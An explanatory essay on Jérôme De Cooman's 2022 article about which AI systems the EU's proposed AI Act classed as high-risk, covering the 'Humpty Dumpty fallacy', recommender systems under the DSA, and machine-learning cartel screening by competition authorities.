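# Jérôme De Cooman's "Humpty Dumpty and High-Risk AI Systems" and the material scope of the EU AI Act

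## The Commission's 2021 proposal and how it sorted AI systems

Jérôme De Cooman's *Humpty Dumpty and High-Risk AI Systems* (2022) examines the European Union's plan to regulate artificial intelligence, particularly which AI systems it would treat as high-risk. The subtitle calls this the plan's *ratione materiae* dimension, or material scope, meaning the range of things a law applies to, as distinct from the persons, places and times it covers. De Cooman was then a doctoral student and teaching assistant at the University of Liège. The forty-page article appeared in the *Market and Competition Law Review*, a peer-reviewed journal from Porto. Its best-known idea is the "Humpty Dumpty fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a system is low-risk because the law does not classify it as high-risk.

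The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then had to amend and adopt it, which took until 2024. The journal received De Cooman's text on 3 December 2021, accepted it on 1 February 2022 and printed it in its April 2022 issue (the university's own record gives 25 May as the publication date), so the paper assesses the Commission's draft and not any later version. Four days before the journal received the manuscript, the presidency of the Council had circulated a first compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It changed Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, which contain most of the rules on scope.

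### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

In 2019 a group of independent experts appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines set out seven voluntary requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. De Cooman finds that the proposal relies heavily on these guidelines, and several of its binding duties fall under the same headings.

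The Commission moved from ethics towards law in its White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document that tied legal duties to risk. Under its main test, AI was high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant harm was to be expected, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. The Commission gave a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduler as an example of something that would normally not count. eucrim's *Spotlight Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the 2021 proposal as the follow-up to the White Paper's aim of dealing with the risks of AI in certain contexts. The Commission consulted the public between the two documents, and *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) studies the results of two such consultations to trace where the rules on high-risk AI came from.

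The proposal kept the idea that riskier systems should face stricter rules, but it replaced the White Paper's general test with lists. It also adopted the approach of EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal's aims include respect for fundamental rights and a single market for lawful and safe AI.

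### What counted as an "AI system"

The European Audiovisual Observatory counted 108 pages and 85 articles in the draft. Anyone who wanted to know how the draft applied to a given piece of software had to determine whether the software was an "AI system" and, if so, which class it belonged to.

For the first step, Article 3(1) of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) set two conditions for software to count as an AI system. The software had to be developed with at least one of the techniques in Annex I. It also had to be able to generate, for objectives defined by humans, outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence the environment it interacts with.

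Annex I held three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The statistical group made the net very wide. Read literally, it takes in a linear regression that forecasts next month's ice cream sales.

The Commission gave its reasons in recital 6 of the explanatory preamble, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) shows next to Parliament's later rewording. The Commission wanted both legal certainty and room for future technology, so it defined AI systems by function and added a list of techniques that it could update on its own under Article 4. Italy thought the definition was too narrow in one respect. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper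 from November of that year, the Italian delegation pointed out that some chips perform a whole AI function, such as biometric recognition, purely in hardware, so a definition that begins with the word "software" might miss them.

The regulation excluded some AI systems, notably those for exclusively military purposes. For the others, meeting the definition of an AI system had very little legal effect by itself. The ice cream forecaster, for example, would have legally been an AI system, but its maker would have had no new duties.

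### Four classes

The duties depended on the second step. The top category was the practices that Article 5 prohibited. Nobody could sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, if physical or psychological harm was likely to result. Public authorities could not score people's trustworthiness and then treat them badly in unrelated contexts, or out of proportion to what they had done. Police could not use "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. This last ban had large exceptions. Police could use the technology to search for specific victims or missing children, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects of certain offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority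 normally had to approve each use beforehand.

The proposal placed the high-risk systems of Article 6 below the banned practices, and providers could sell them once the systems met mandatory requirements. Article 52 set transparency duties for another group. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and when a video was a deepfake. A system could fall into both groups, as a tool that reads candidates' emotions from their faces in job interviews would have.

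All other systems fell into what De Cooman calls the residual category. Under Article 69, the Commission and the member states were only to promote codes of conduct through which providers could voluntarily apply the high-risk requirements to these systems.

The European Commission's launch page, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. De Cooman calls them unacceptable, high, specific and non-high. Unlike "minimal", which describes how dangerous a system is, "non-high" describes only its legal category. Article 69 is closer to De Cooman's wording, since it covers "AI systems other than high-risk AI systems". The lowest class had no test of its own and included any system that did not qualify for another class.

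According to recital 1 of the Commission's proposal, as the European Parliament reprinted it, the regulation would prevent member states from restricting AI systems unless it explicitly authorised them to. On a strict reading, a national parliament worried about a system in the residual category could not simply have written stricter AI rules for it.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) dealt with AI in products that EU safety law already covered. It classed an AI system as high-risk if two conditions were both met. First, the system had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex II, or be such a product itself. Second, that product had to require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body, not just the manufacturer, checks the product before it goes on sale.

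A lift might use a camera and a trained neural network to check that the doorway is clear before the car moves. This is an AI system because the neural network is machine learning. It is also a "safety component" under Article 3(14), because it performs a safety function and its failure could injure someone; either would be enough. The directive on lifts is on the Annex II list, and under it a notified body (an inspection organisation that a member state has designated) takes part in the assessment of new lifts. The door system is therefore high-risk. Software in the same lift that only predicts where it will be called next, to shorten the wait, is not high-risk as long as a wrong prediction could not injure anyone.

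The condition about outside assessment could change the result by itself. Toys were also on the Annex II list, but a toymaker who fully followed the harmonised European safety standards could certify a toy without an outside body. An AI safety component in that toy would then not have been classed as high-risk by this route.

High-risk AI systems covered by the twelve laws in Section A of Annex II, on products such as lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices, were subject to the full set of AI duties. Section B listed the laws on cars, tractors, trains, ships and aircraft. Under Article 2(2), the only part of the regulation that applied to products under those laws was the Commission's periodic review. The Commission would also have to take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it next wrote technical rules under the transport laws. The AI that brakes a driverless car was therefore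 nominally high-risk, but none of the AI duties applied to it directly.

The other route, Article 6(2), was independent of product law. A system was high-risk if its intended use was listed in Annex III, which grouped specific uses under eight areas.

| Area in Annex III (2021) | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometric identification and categorisation | Identifying people at a distance, live or afterwards |
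| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Deciding on access or assigning people to institutions; assessing students and people who sit admission tests |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment; promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring of workers |
| 5. Essential private and public services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; dispatching emergency services |
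| 6. Law enforcement | Seven uses, including predicting offences, lie detection and judging the reliability of evidence |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Four uses: lie detection, risk assessment of travellers, document checks, help with asylum and visa applications |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to research facts and law and to apply the law |

The areas contain 21 uses in total, 11 of them by police and border authorities. The areas are also broader than the uses listed under them. For example, the eighth area's title includes "democratic processes", but its only listed use is about courts.

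Suppose a company trains a model on past admissions decisions and sells it to universities to score applicants. The tool is high-risk because Area 3 includes AI for deciding access to educational institutions. This classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Nobody has to show that the tool has harmed an applicant or is likely to. If the company sells the same model to a golf club for sorting membership applications, that version is not high-risk.

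Classification could also depend on a firm's size. The proposal listed credit scoring as high-risk, except when a micro or small enterprise built the system and put it into service for its own use. Someone refused credit by such a lender would have had the same loss as someone refused by a larger one, but less protection.

### What followed from the label

Once a system was high-risk, most of the burden fell on the provider, the company that develops it and puts its name on it. Article 9 required a risk management process over the system's whole life, and Articles 10 to 15 contained the substantive requirements. For the admissions tool they come to roughly this:

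- **Data (Article 10).** The training data must be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete", and the provider must examine them for bias. Past admissions decisions would need a hard look here.
- **Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12).** The provider writes technical documentation before the first sale, and the tool records events automatically while it runs.
- **Information for users (Article 13).** The university gets instructions that cover the tool's accuracy, its limits and its performance on the groups of people it will score.
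- **Human oversight (Article 14).** Staff must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay alert to the habit of trusting its scores too much, and overrule it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The provider declares how accurate the tool is and protects it against errors and attacks, including attempts to tamper with the training data.

In the proposal, "user" means the organisation that runs the system, not the applicant. Article 13 therefore did not require anyone to inform the applicant, who has the most at stake.

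Before selling the tool, the provider had to put it through a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider carried out this assessment internally, so the admissions tool, unlike the lift, would have reached the market without an outside inspection. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for breaking the data rules or using a prohibited practice, and €20 million or 4% for most other breaches. Classification mattered a great deal because a provider in the residual category risked none of these fines, even if it ignored every voluntary code.

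### How the list could grow

The Commission knew that a fixed list would become outdated, so Article 7 allowed it to add uses to Annex III by delegated act. The Commission adopts a delegated act alone, and the act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Article 7 did not allow the Commission to remove uses from the list.

To be added to the list, a new use had to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great, in severity and probability, as the risk from systems already listed. The European Commission did not propose an absolute level at which a risk becomes high, but it did set out criteria for the comparison. These included how widely people use the system, what harm it has already done, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, whether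 the outcome is easy to reverse, and whether existing law offers a remedy.

For example, the 2021 list did not mention software that watches students through their webcams for signs of cheating, but such software belongs to education, which is area 3. The Commission would have had a decent case for adding it, because students often cannot refuse it, the university has power over them, and a false accusation can be hard to undo.

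A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, by contrast, fits none of the eight areas. Even if the Commission had concluded that such a chatbot was worse than anything on the list by every one of its own criteria, Article 7 would have given it no power to add it. Article 84 required the Commission to consider once a year whether Annex III needed amending, and the Commission could propose changes to the regulation itself. But adding a ninth area would have required new legislation, which both Parliament and the Council had to approve.

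## The article's argument that unlisted systems can still be high-risk

The fallacy takes its name from a quarrel in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Humpty Dumpty says that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". Alice objects that the word doesn't mean that, and he answers that a word he uses "means just what I choose it to mean". When Alice doubts that anyone can make words mean so many different things, he replies that the only question is who is to be master.

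Inside its own law, a legislator really is master of its words. Whatever the regulation defines as high-risk is high-risk for every court and company in the Union, but the definition has no effect on how dangerous a piece of software is. De Cooman, who offers the name as a joke and a tribute to Carroll, thinks that readers of the proposal could easily lose sight of this. The argument has four steps:

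1. The Commission listed the high-risk systems exhaustively. A system that meets neither test in Article 6 is not high-risk in law, whatever it does to people.
2. Apart from the banned practices and the systems with transparency duties, everything else goes into the residual category. Nobody has to examine a system before it ends up there.
3. The label determines what the provider must do. It does not tell anyone how likely the system is to cause harm, or how bad the harm would be.
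4. Some systems in the residual category may therefore be as dangerous as the listed ones, and their providers would have no binding duties under the regulation.

De Cooman writes that the Commission "comes dangerously close" to the fallacy, but does not say that it commits it. The article's examples are recommender systems for consumers and for competition authorities.

The European Parliament drew up its own exhaustive list of high-risk sectors and uses in October 2020. It included insurance, electoral processes and political campaigns, according to Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*. The Commission's list, published six months later, included none of these. The same voter-targeting software would therefore have been high-risk under Parliament's list but residual under the Commission's.

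### No definition of risk, and little in the middle

De Cooman criticises the proposal for leaving "risk" undefined, although Article 3 defined 44 other terms. Without a definition, it is hard to check whether the right systems are on the list. The comparison in Article 7 was only a partial substitute because it measured new uses against those already listed, so any mistake in the original list would have carried over into the additions.

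A good definition would have been hard to write. Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that EU environmental and health law usually deals with measurable threats of physical harm, while the AI proposal was mainly about violations of fundamental rights. An engineer can estimate how many people a faulty lift door will injure per million trips, but no comparable figure exists for the wrong done to a job applicant whom a program rejects for no good reason.

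De Cooman also complains that the proposal deals with the extremes of risk and neglects the middle. The layout of the text supports this, since Articles 6 to 51 covered high-risk systems, while the transparency class had only Article 52 and the residual category only Article 69. The transparency class wasn't really a middle step either, because it depended mostly on whether people might be deceived or analysed without knowing it, rather than on how much harm a system could do. A system slightly less risky than credit scoring could therefore have no duties, even though credit scoring had the full set.

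De Cooman argues that legislators may concentrate on the extremes because public fear and well-known cases influence what gets regulated. The article's example is nuclear power. Most people can name Chernobyl, but few could name a disaster caused by coal smoke, although coal has killed far more people for each unit of electricity. The same could happen with AI, especially since, as De Cooman notes, the Commission itself admitted that evidence of AI harms was scarce.

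### The evidence behind the list

Much of the argument depends on how the Commission chose the listed uses. If it had surveyed every use of AI, measured the harms and listed the worst, a system's absence from the list would be decent evidence that the system was fairly safe. The inference that De Cooman calls a fallacy would then be reasonable, though still not conclusive.

De Cooman and Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a colleague at Liège, examined this in two studies. In the first, they compared the proposal with the results of the Commission's public consultation on its White Paper. The consultation ran from February to June 2020 and received 1,216 responses from companies, public bodies, campaign groups, academics and citizens. It had 60 questions, 42 of them with ready-made answers. Over 37% of respondents wanted new legislation, 29% thought existing law might have gaps, and fewer than 3% thought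 existing law was good enough. About 38% agreed that new compulsory rules should be limited to high-risk AI, and 27% disagreed.

The Commission asked people whether they agreed with the White Paper's definition of "high-risk", not what they understood by the term. 21.63% agreed, 4.52% disagreed and 63.08% gave no answer. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that only a minority supported the definition and that the Commission went ahead without a consensus. This seems too harsh. More than four in five of those who took a side agreed, and those who gave no answer may have been doubtful, indifferent or tired of a long questionnaire. The proposal also replaced the White Paper's general test with lists, so its definition was slightly different from the one respondents had seen.

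The other consultation, on an early outline of the Commission's policy options, drew 131 responses. The Commission published no statistics on their content, so Grozdanovski and De Cooman made their own count. Roughly 45% of respondents wanted mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only, about 26% thought non-binding rules were a good start, and 13% preferred a combination of the two. Fewer than 5% saw no need for a new instrument. The Commission did, then, have support for its basic decision to concentrate on high-risk systems.

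The Commission had less support for the form of the law. In their written comments on both consultations, respondents tended to prefer separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed a single law for all of them. This is the two authors' best evidence that the consultations had little influence, though they don't count how many respondents held this view. They had no access to the more than 450 position papers that respondents had attached, and relied partly on the Commission's summary.

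The 2020 consultation also allows a rough check of De Cooman's point about public fear. Several of the AI uses that most worried respondents, such as recruitment tools, predictive policing and remote biometric identification, were on the Commission's list a year later, but others were not. The proposal excluded military AI, and therefore lethal autonomous weapons, and its only specific rule against political disinformation was the duty to label deepfakes. Driverless cars were high-risk in name, but the AI duties did not apply to them directly. Fear may have helped put some uses on the list, but it can't have been the only factor.

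In the second study, Grozdanovski and De Cooman call the consultations a "pro-forma fact-finding enterprise" to support a choice the Commission had already made. They also argue that the Commission would struggle to meet the standard in *Monsanto*, a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice expected regulators to use the best available evidence when they lacked conclusive proof of harm. But they suspect the Court might accept the AI rules anyway, because the rules fit existing EU law and the Union's fundamental values.

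The "pro-forma" verdict is based on only part of the record. The Commission also cited an external study of AI risks, five closed expert webinars, a literature review and a catalogue of 132 uses of AI. Grozdanovski and De Cooman acknowledge that they could not obtain the external study or attend the webinars. Their work shows that the consultations had little influence on the form of the law, but it cannot show that the list lacked evidence. Opinions are also weak evidence of danger, and following the respondents would not have given the Commission a much better list. Their studies do support De Cooman's argument in a more limited way. If even two specialists could not trace how the Commission got from its evidence to its list, nobody outside the Commission had much reason to treat an unlisted system as safe.

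### Whether voluntary codes could fill the gap

The Commission addressed the residual category through the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 69. De Cooman expects little from them because such codes seldom change what people do, and cites an experiment on software developers in support.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM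 code and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short ethical dilemmas, such as whether to take company data home on a personal drive or to write software that cheats an emissions test. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

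This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that codes have no effect. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code (28%) chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not (44%). That difference would matter in real life, but with a sample this small it could be due to chance. Both groups had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that. It also recorded only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

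The codes in Article 69 would also have differed from the ACM's because they were meant for companies and would have covered concrete matters such as data quality and human oversight. A company that publicly commits to testing its training data may behave differently from a developer who has skimmed a page of principles. The greater problem is probably that the companies with the riskiest unlisted products would be the least likely to sign up, since they would have the most to lose.

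Others had doubts about voluntary rules too. The Commission's expert group relied on voluntary compliance in the 2018 draft of its ethics guidelines but, according to Grozdanovski and De Cooman, dropped it as a general solution after strong criticism. In April 2022 an amendment in the European Parliament's culture and education committee, reproduced in the Parltrack database, proposed ethical principles for all AI systems and mandatory codes of conduct. Mandatory codes would have closed much of the gap that De Cooman describes, although companies might have found them little different from a law.

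### Is it really a fallacy?

A defender of the Commission could reply that a legal class is only a stipulation. A law that sets the voting age at 18 does not imply that every 17-year-old lacks judgment. Likewise, the Commission could impose extra duties on some systems without claiming that the rest were harmless. It came close to denying that they were harmless in recital 82, where it wrote that AI products outside the high-risk class should nevertheless be safe and called general product safety law a "safety net".

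The Commission also defended the proposal as proportionate because it would impose burdens "only when an AI system is likely to pose high risks", in a passage that Grozdanovski and De Cooman quote. This means that every system with burdens is risky, but not that every risky system has burdens. The Humpty Dumpty fallacy is confusing these two claims, and the Commission's wording expresses only the first.

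It did make the confusion easy, though, because its launch page called the lowest class "minimal risk" when nobody had checked that description for most of the systems in it. The phrase remains in use. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the bottom tier of the adopted Act as "minimal-risk (largely unregulated)", which implies that systems without duties pose little danger. De Cooman's term "non-high-risk" is clumsier but safer, because it doesn't imply that the risk is minimal.

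Another reply is that data protection, consumer, discrimination and product liability law would still have applied to unlisted systems. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess the impact of any processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights, whether or not the use is on a list. The party that targets voters would probably have to carry out such an assessment, and the law treats data on political opinions as sensitive. So step 4 is true only of duties under the AI regulation.

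Even under these other laws, the maker of the targeting software would not have had to declare how accurate it was, keep technical documentation for the authorities or design it so that staff could overrule it. A member state could not easily have added such duties, given the bar on national restrictions in recital 1.

The bigger weakness is a missing premise. The fact that an unlisted system may be dangerous shows that the law is wrong only if legal duties should follow actual risk. The Commission could hardly reject this principle, since it called its own approach risk-based, but it could say that other principles matter too, such as legal certainty. A company can read a list and know whether its system counts as high-risk, whereas under a general test it might have to wait for a court to decide. Cabral, who writes about the Act as adopted, accepts that lists are in theory better for legal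 certainty but argues that they may be too inflexible to remain useful as technology changes.

A legislator can reasonably accept that a list will miss some dangerous systems if they can be added later. The proposal was weakest here because Article 7 confined additions to the eight existing areas. De Cooman's argument is convincing against a closed list that is hard to correct, but much less convincing against lists in general.

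### What the article does not try to do

De Cooman warns against regulating too much as well as too little. The two warnings are compatible, because a list can include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones at the same time. It is harder to act on both. With so little evidence of harm, a longer list would probably catch more harmless systems, and a shorter one would miss more dangerous ones. Only a better test could reduce both mistakes, and the article doesn't propose one to replace Article 6. A reader who accepts the whole argument still doesn't know which systems should have been high-risk.

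De Cooman also does not discuss the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). He considers how the ice cream forecaster would be classified if it counted as AI, but not whether it should count. He also says little about legal uncertainty. He criticises the "astounding complexity" of the high-risk definition and expects it to cause practical problems, but does not analyse where courts or companies would disagree about its meaning.

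De Cooman praises the high-risk requirements on transparency and human oversight, and argues that they could have helped with the problems in both of the article's examples if they had applied.

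## Two test cases: recommender systems and cartel screening

De Cooman tests the argument on two kinds of software that the proposal left in the residual category. One chooses what consumers see online, such as the next video or the products at the top of a shop's page. The other searches market data for signs of a cartel, a secret agreement between firms to fix prices or share out customers, and suggests to a competition authority where to look. Both are recommender systems in a broad sense. *Without Any Prejudice?*, De Cooman's companion paper for a June 2022 workshop, takes this usage from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who applies the term to software that guides people towards the choice it has calculated to be best but formally leaves the decision to them.

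### Hypernudging and the Commission's answer

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without taking the others away. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges everyone in the same way. A "hypernudge", another of Yeung's terms, is a nudge that software tailors to one person and keeps adjusting. If a viewer finishes a clip about dieting and skips one about football, a video app shows more clips about dieting, records the viewer's reaction and adjusts again. The viewer is free to choose something else, but can't see what the app has inferred or compare the feed with someone else's identical one, because nobody else has the same feed.

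The Commission left these systems off its list because it thought other laws could deal with them. It argued in its explanatory memorandum that data protection, consumer and digital services law could cover the manipulation of adults by keeping people informed and letting them refuse profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's traits from their data). For recommender systems, the main law was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission had proposed in December 2020. Article 29 of that draft required very large platforms to explain in their terms and conditions how their recommender systems ranked content, and to offer at least one ranking that did not use profiling.

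De Cooman objects that people do not read terms and conditions, so an explanation placed there informs hardly anyone. De Cooman also objects that the duty covered only platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, although a smaller platform can hypernudge each of its users just as effectively. The first objection applies more strongly to the explanation than to the choice of ranking, because a visible switch would help even users who had never opened the terms.

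### The DSA as adopted

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, six months after De Cooman's article appeared, and the final text only partly addresses the objections. Article 27 extends the duty to explain recommender systems to all online platforms except those run by micro and small firms. The explanation still belongs in the terms and conditions, but a platform that offers several rankings must now let people switch between them where the ranked content appears.

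Article 38 requires only the very large services to offer a ranking without profiling. They do not have to make it the default, and if nudging works, most people will probably stay with the feed they are given.

The DSA also leaves out some recommender systems. Under the DSA, an "online platform" distributes content or offers from its users. This excludes streaming services that show only films they have licensed and shops that sell only their own stock, so Articles 27 and 38 do not apply to their recommender systems, however many customers they have.

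The DSA requires much more than explanations from the largest platforms. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. So the EU treats the biggest social media feeds as possible sources of serious harm under the DSA, but doesn't classify them as high-risk under the AI Act. This is good evidence for De Cooman's main point that an unlisted system is not necessarily safe. It also supports the Commission's answer that another law would deal with the problem, since the DSA now does so for the biggest platforms.

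De Cooman's further claim, that the AI proposal's high-risk requirements could have helped, is less convincing in the case of consumers. Article 13 would have required instructions for the organisation running the system, but a social media company usually runs the feed it has built, so it would have been writing instructions for itself. Human oversight under Article 14 is also hard to picture for a system that makes billions of small choices a day. Risk management under Article 9 would have been more useful, and it resembles what the DSA now requires of very large platforms.

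### Parliament's amendment and the rules on elections

The European Parliament tried to classify some recommender systems as high-risk. Its negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023 according to European Sources Online, added two entries to area 8 of Annex III, on justice and democratic processes. One covered AI intended to influence elections, and the other covered the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend content posted by their users.

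Only the entry on elections survived the negotiations with the Council. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list two uses under area 8, assisting judges and influencing votes, and describe the list as exhaustive. Parliament's dropped amendment would have done little to address De Cooman's objection about size. It used the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, so it would have added duties for the platforms that already had the most duties and none for smaller platforms, shops or streaming services.

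The surviving entry covers a few recommender systems. The European Union's *Recital 62* explains that the entry applies to AI intended to influence the result of a vote or how people vote, but not to tools whose output voters never encounter, such as software for organising a campaign. Voter-targeting software, which was missing from the 2021 list, is therefore high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes among its draft examples "specialised recommender systems" used to target political advertisements, and apps that match voters to parties based on their questionnaire answers.

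The draft examples do not mention ordinary social media feeds, and the word "intended" probably keeps them out, since the European Commission still goes by the purpose the provider has defined. A company that designs a feed to keep people watching does not intend to influence an election, even if the feed does so. A matching app with a few thousand visitors can thus be high-risk while a feed that selects political news for tens of millions of people is not. Relying on intended purpose is practical because a provider knows that purpose in advance and can't easily know its system's effect on an election, but it is a poor guide to which of the two systems is more dangerous.

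The high-risk duties do not yet apply even to the systems that the election entry covers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses until December 2027.

The bans in Article 5 of the Act have applied since February 2025 and do not depend on any list of sectors. They are somewhat wider than those in the proposal because they also cover purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people's social or economic situation. But the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A gambling site that detected which customers were in debt and timed its offers for when they were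 most vulnerable might well break the ban, but a feed that keeps someone up too late almost certainly would not.

In December 2026, most consumer recommender systems remain outside the high-risk class, so De Cooman's classification of them still holds. The gap in protection is smaller than the article described, and now mostly affects services that are small or that the DSA does not count as platforms.

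### How cartel screening works and goes wrong

Cartels are secret, so competition authorities have long relied on leniency programmes, which offer amnesty to the first member that confesses. De Cooman points out that these programmes work best when firms fear that the authority will find them anyway. He cites a 2020 report in which the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission was opening fewer cases on its own initiative. Screening is meant to make the threat of detection credible again.

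A structural screen identifies markets where a cartel would be easy to run, for instance because there are few sellers and newcomers find it hard to enter. A behavioural screen detects signs of a cartel, such as prices that hardly vary or market shares that stay the same year after year. Authorities typically use a structural screen to select markets, then apply a behavioural screen to them. Machine learning can find such patterns in more data than officials could read, and De Cooman cites studies that found it highly accurate.

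High accuracy does not mean that most of the markets it flags contain cartels, because cartels are rare.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, 20 of which have cartels. The screen flags 80% of the markets with cartels and 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a cartel | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent markets | 98 | 882 | 980 |
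| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (about 14%) are right. The screen is still useful, since an official who picked markets at random would find a cartel 2% of the time. If the authority ran a second screen on the 114 flagged markets, with the same error rates and independent errors, it would be left with about 13 cartels and 10 innocent markets. More than half the flags would then be right, but the authority would have missed about 7 of the 20 cartels instead of 4.

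False alarms happen because lawful behaviour can look like collusion. Two petrol stations on the same road may charge the same price because each owner can see the other's sign. In slides for a later talk, De Cooman notes that screening does not distinguish such parallel behaviour from an illegal agreement, and that mistakes waste the authority's time or may lead it to condemn legitimate competition. Screening also misses cartels that don't fit the expected pattern. For example, changing demand normally makes a cartel harder to hold together, but rising demand can make it easier if newcomers are shut out. A screen that treated all changes in demand as evidence against a cartel would miss these cases.

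Officials can make the errors worse by trusting the tool too much. De Cooman describes this automation bias as relying on an automated decision even when one suspects a malfunction. In the illustration, an official who has heard that the screen catches 80% of cartels could easily think that a flag is 80% likely to be right. Leaving the final decision to that official then gives little protection, because the official overestimates the chance that the flag is right.

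Retraining can make these errors worse. Suppose the authority investigates only flagged markets and retrains the screen on the results. The 16 cartels it found become examples of guilt, but the 4 it missed are never investigated and may enter the new training data as examples of innocence. That would make the next version even less likely to flag similar markets. The authority's success rate may appear to improve every year while it stops detecting one type of cartel. De Cooman asks in the slides whether the cartels that authorities have discovered are representative of all cartels, and there is no easy way to find out. Leniency applications help because they can reveal cartels that the screen missed. Investigating a few unflagged markets at random would also help.

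De Cooman returned to this question in a later study. According to a *Publication alert* from EU Legal Studies, a research group in Liège, he argues that algorithms can make procedures fairer by removing human noise and bias. But he finds the overall effect on fairness "far from clear", because they may introduce new biases.

### Competition authorities under the proposal

De Cooman argued in the 2022 article that cartel screening tools fell outside the high-risk class. The Commission had declared the proposal "without prejudice to the application of Union competition law", the usual formula for leaving another body of law unchanged. Annex III included tools for law enforcement, but it defined law enforcement by reference to criminal offences, and EU law states that the EU's own competition fines are not criminal.

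The Commission's staff cited the American case of *Loomis* in a working document on the proposal, and De Cooman takes this as one sign that "criminal offences" meant ordinary criminal law. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Loomis could not examine the program because its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits.

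The comparison also supports his wider argument. A sentencing judge and a competition official can both receive a score from a program they cannot check, and both may trust it too much. The proposal would have classed the judge's tool as high-risk but not the official's.

The high-risk requirements suit cartel screening much better than consumer feeds because, under Articles 13 and 14, the officials who interpret the score would have been alerted to the tool's limits and to automation bias. Article 15 also required providers to address feedback loops in systems that kept learning after release.

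But the accuracy figure that Article 15 also required could have misled officials. The screen in the illustration classifies 898 of 1,000 markets correctly, so its provider could truthfully call it 90% accurate even though about six out of seven flags are wrong. A screen that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Officials would need to know what share of flags are right, a figure Article 15 did not specifically require.

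### The companion paper's different answer

In *Without Any Prejudice?*, De Cooman reads the "without prejudice" clause as protecting only the substance of competition law (the bans on cartels and on abuse of a dominant position), not the procedures authorities use to enforce it. The clause would then exempt no authority's screening tools. Whether the tools fell within scope would depend on whether a breach of competition law was a criminal offence, which varies between member states.

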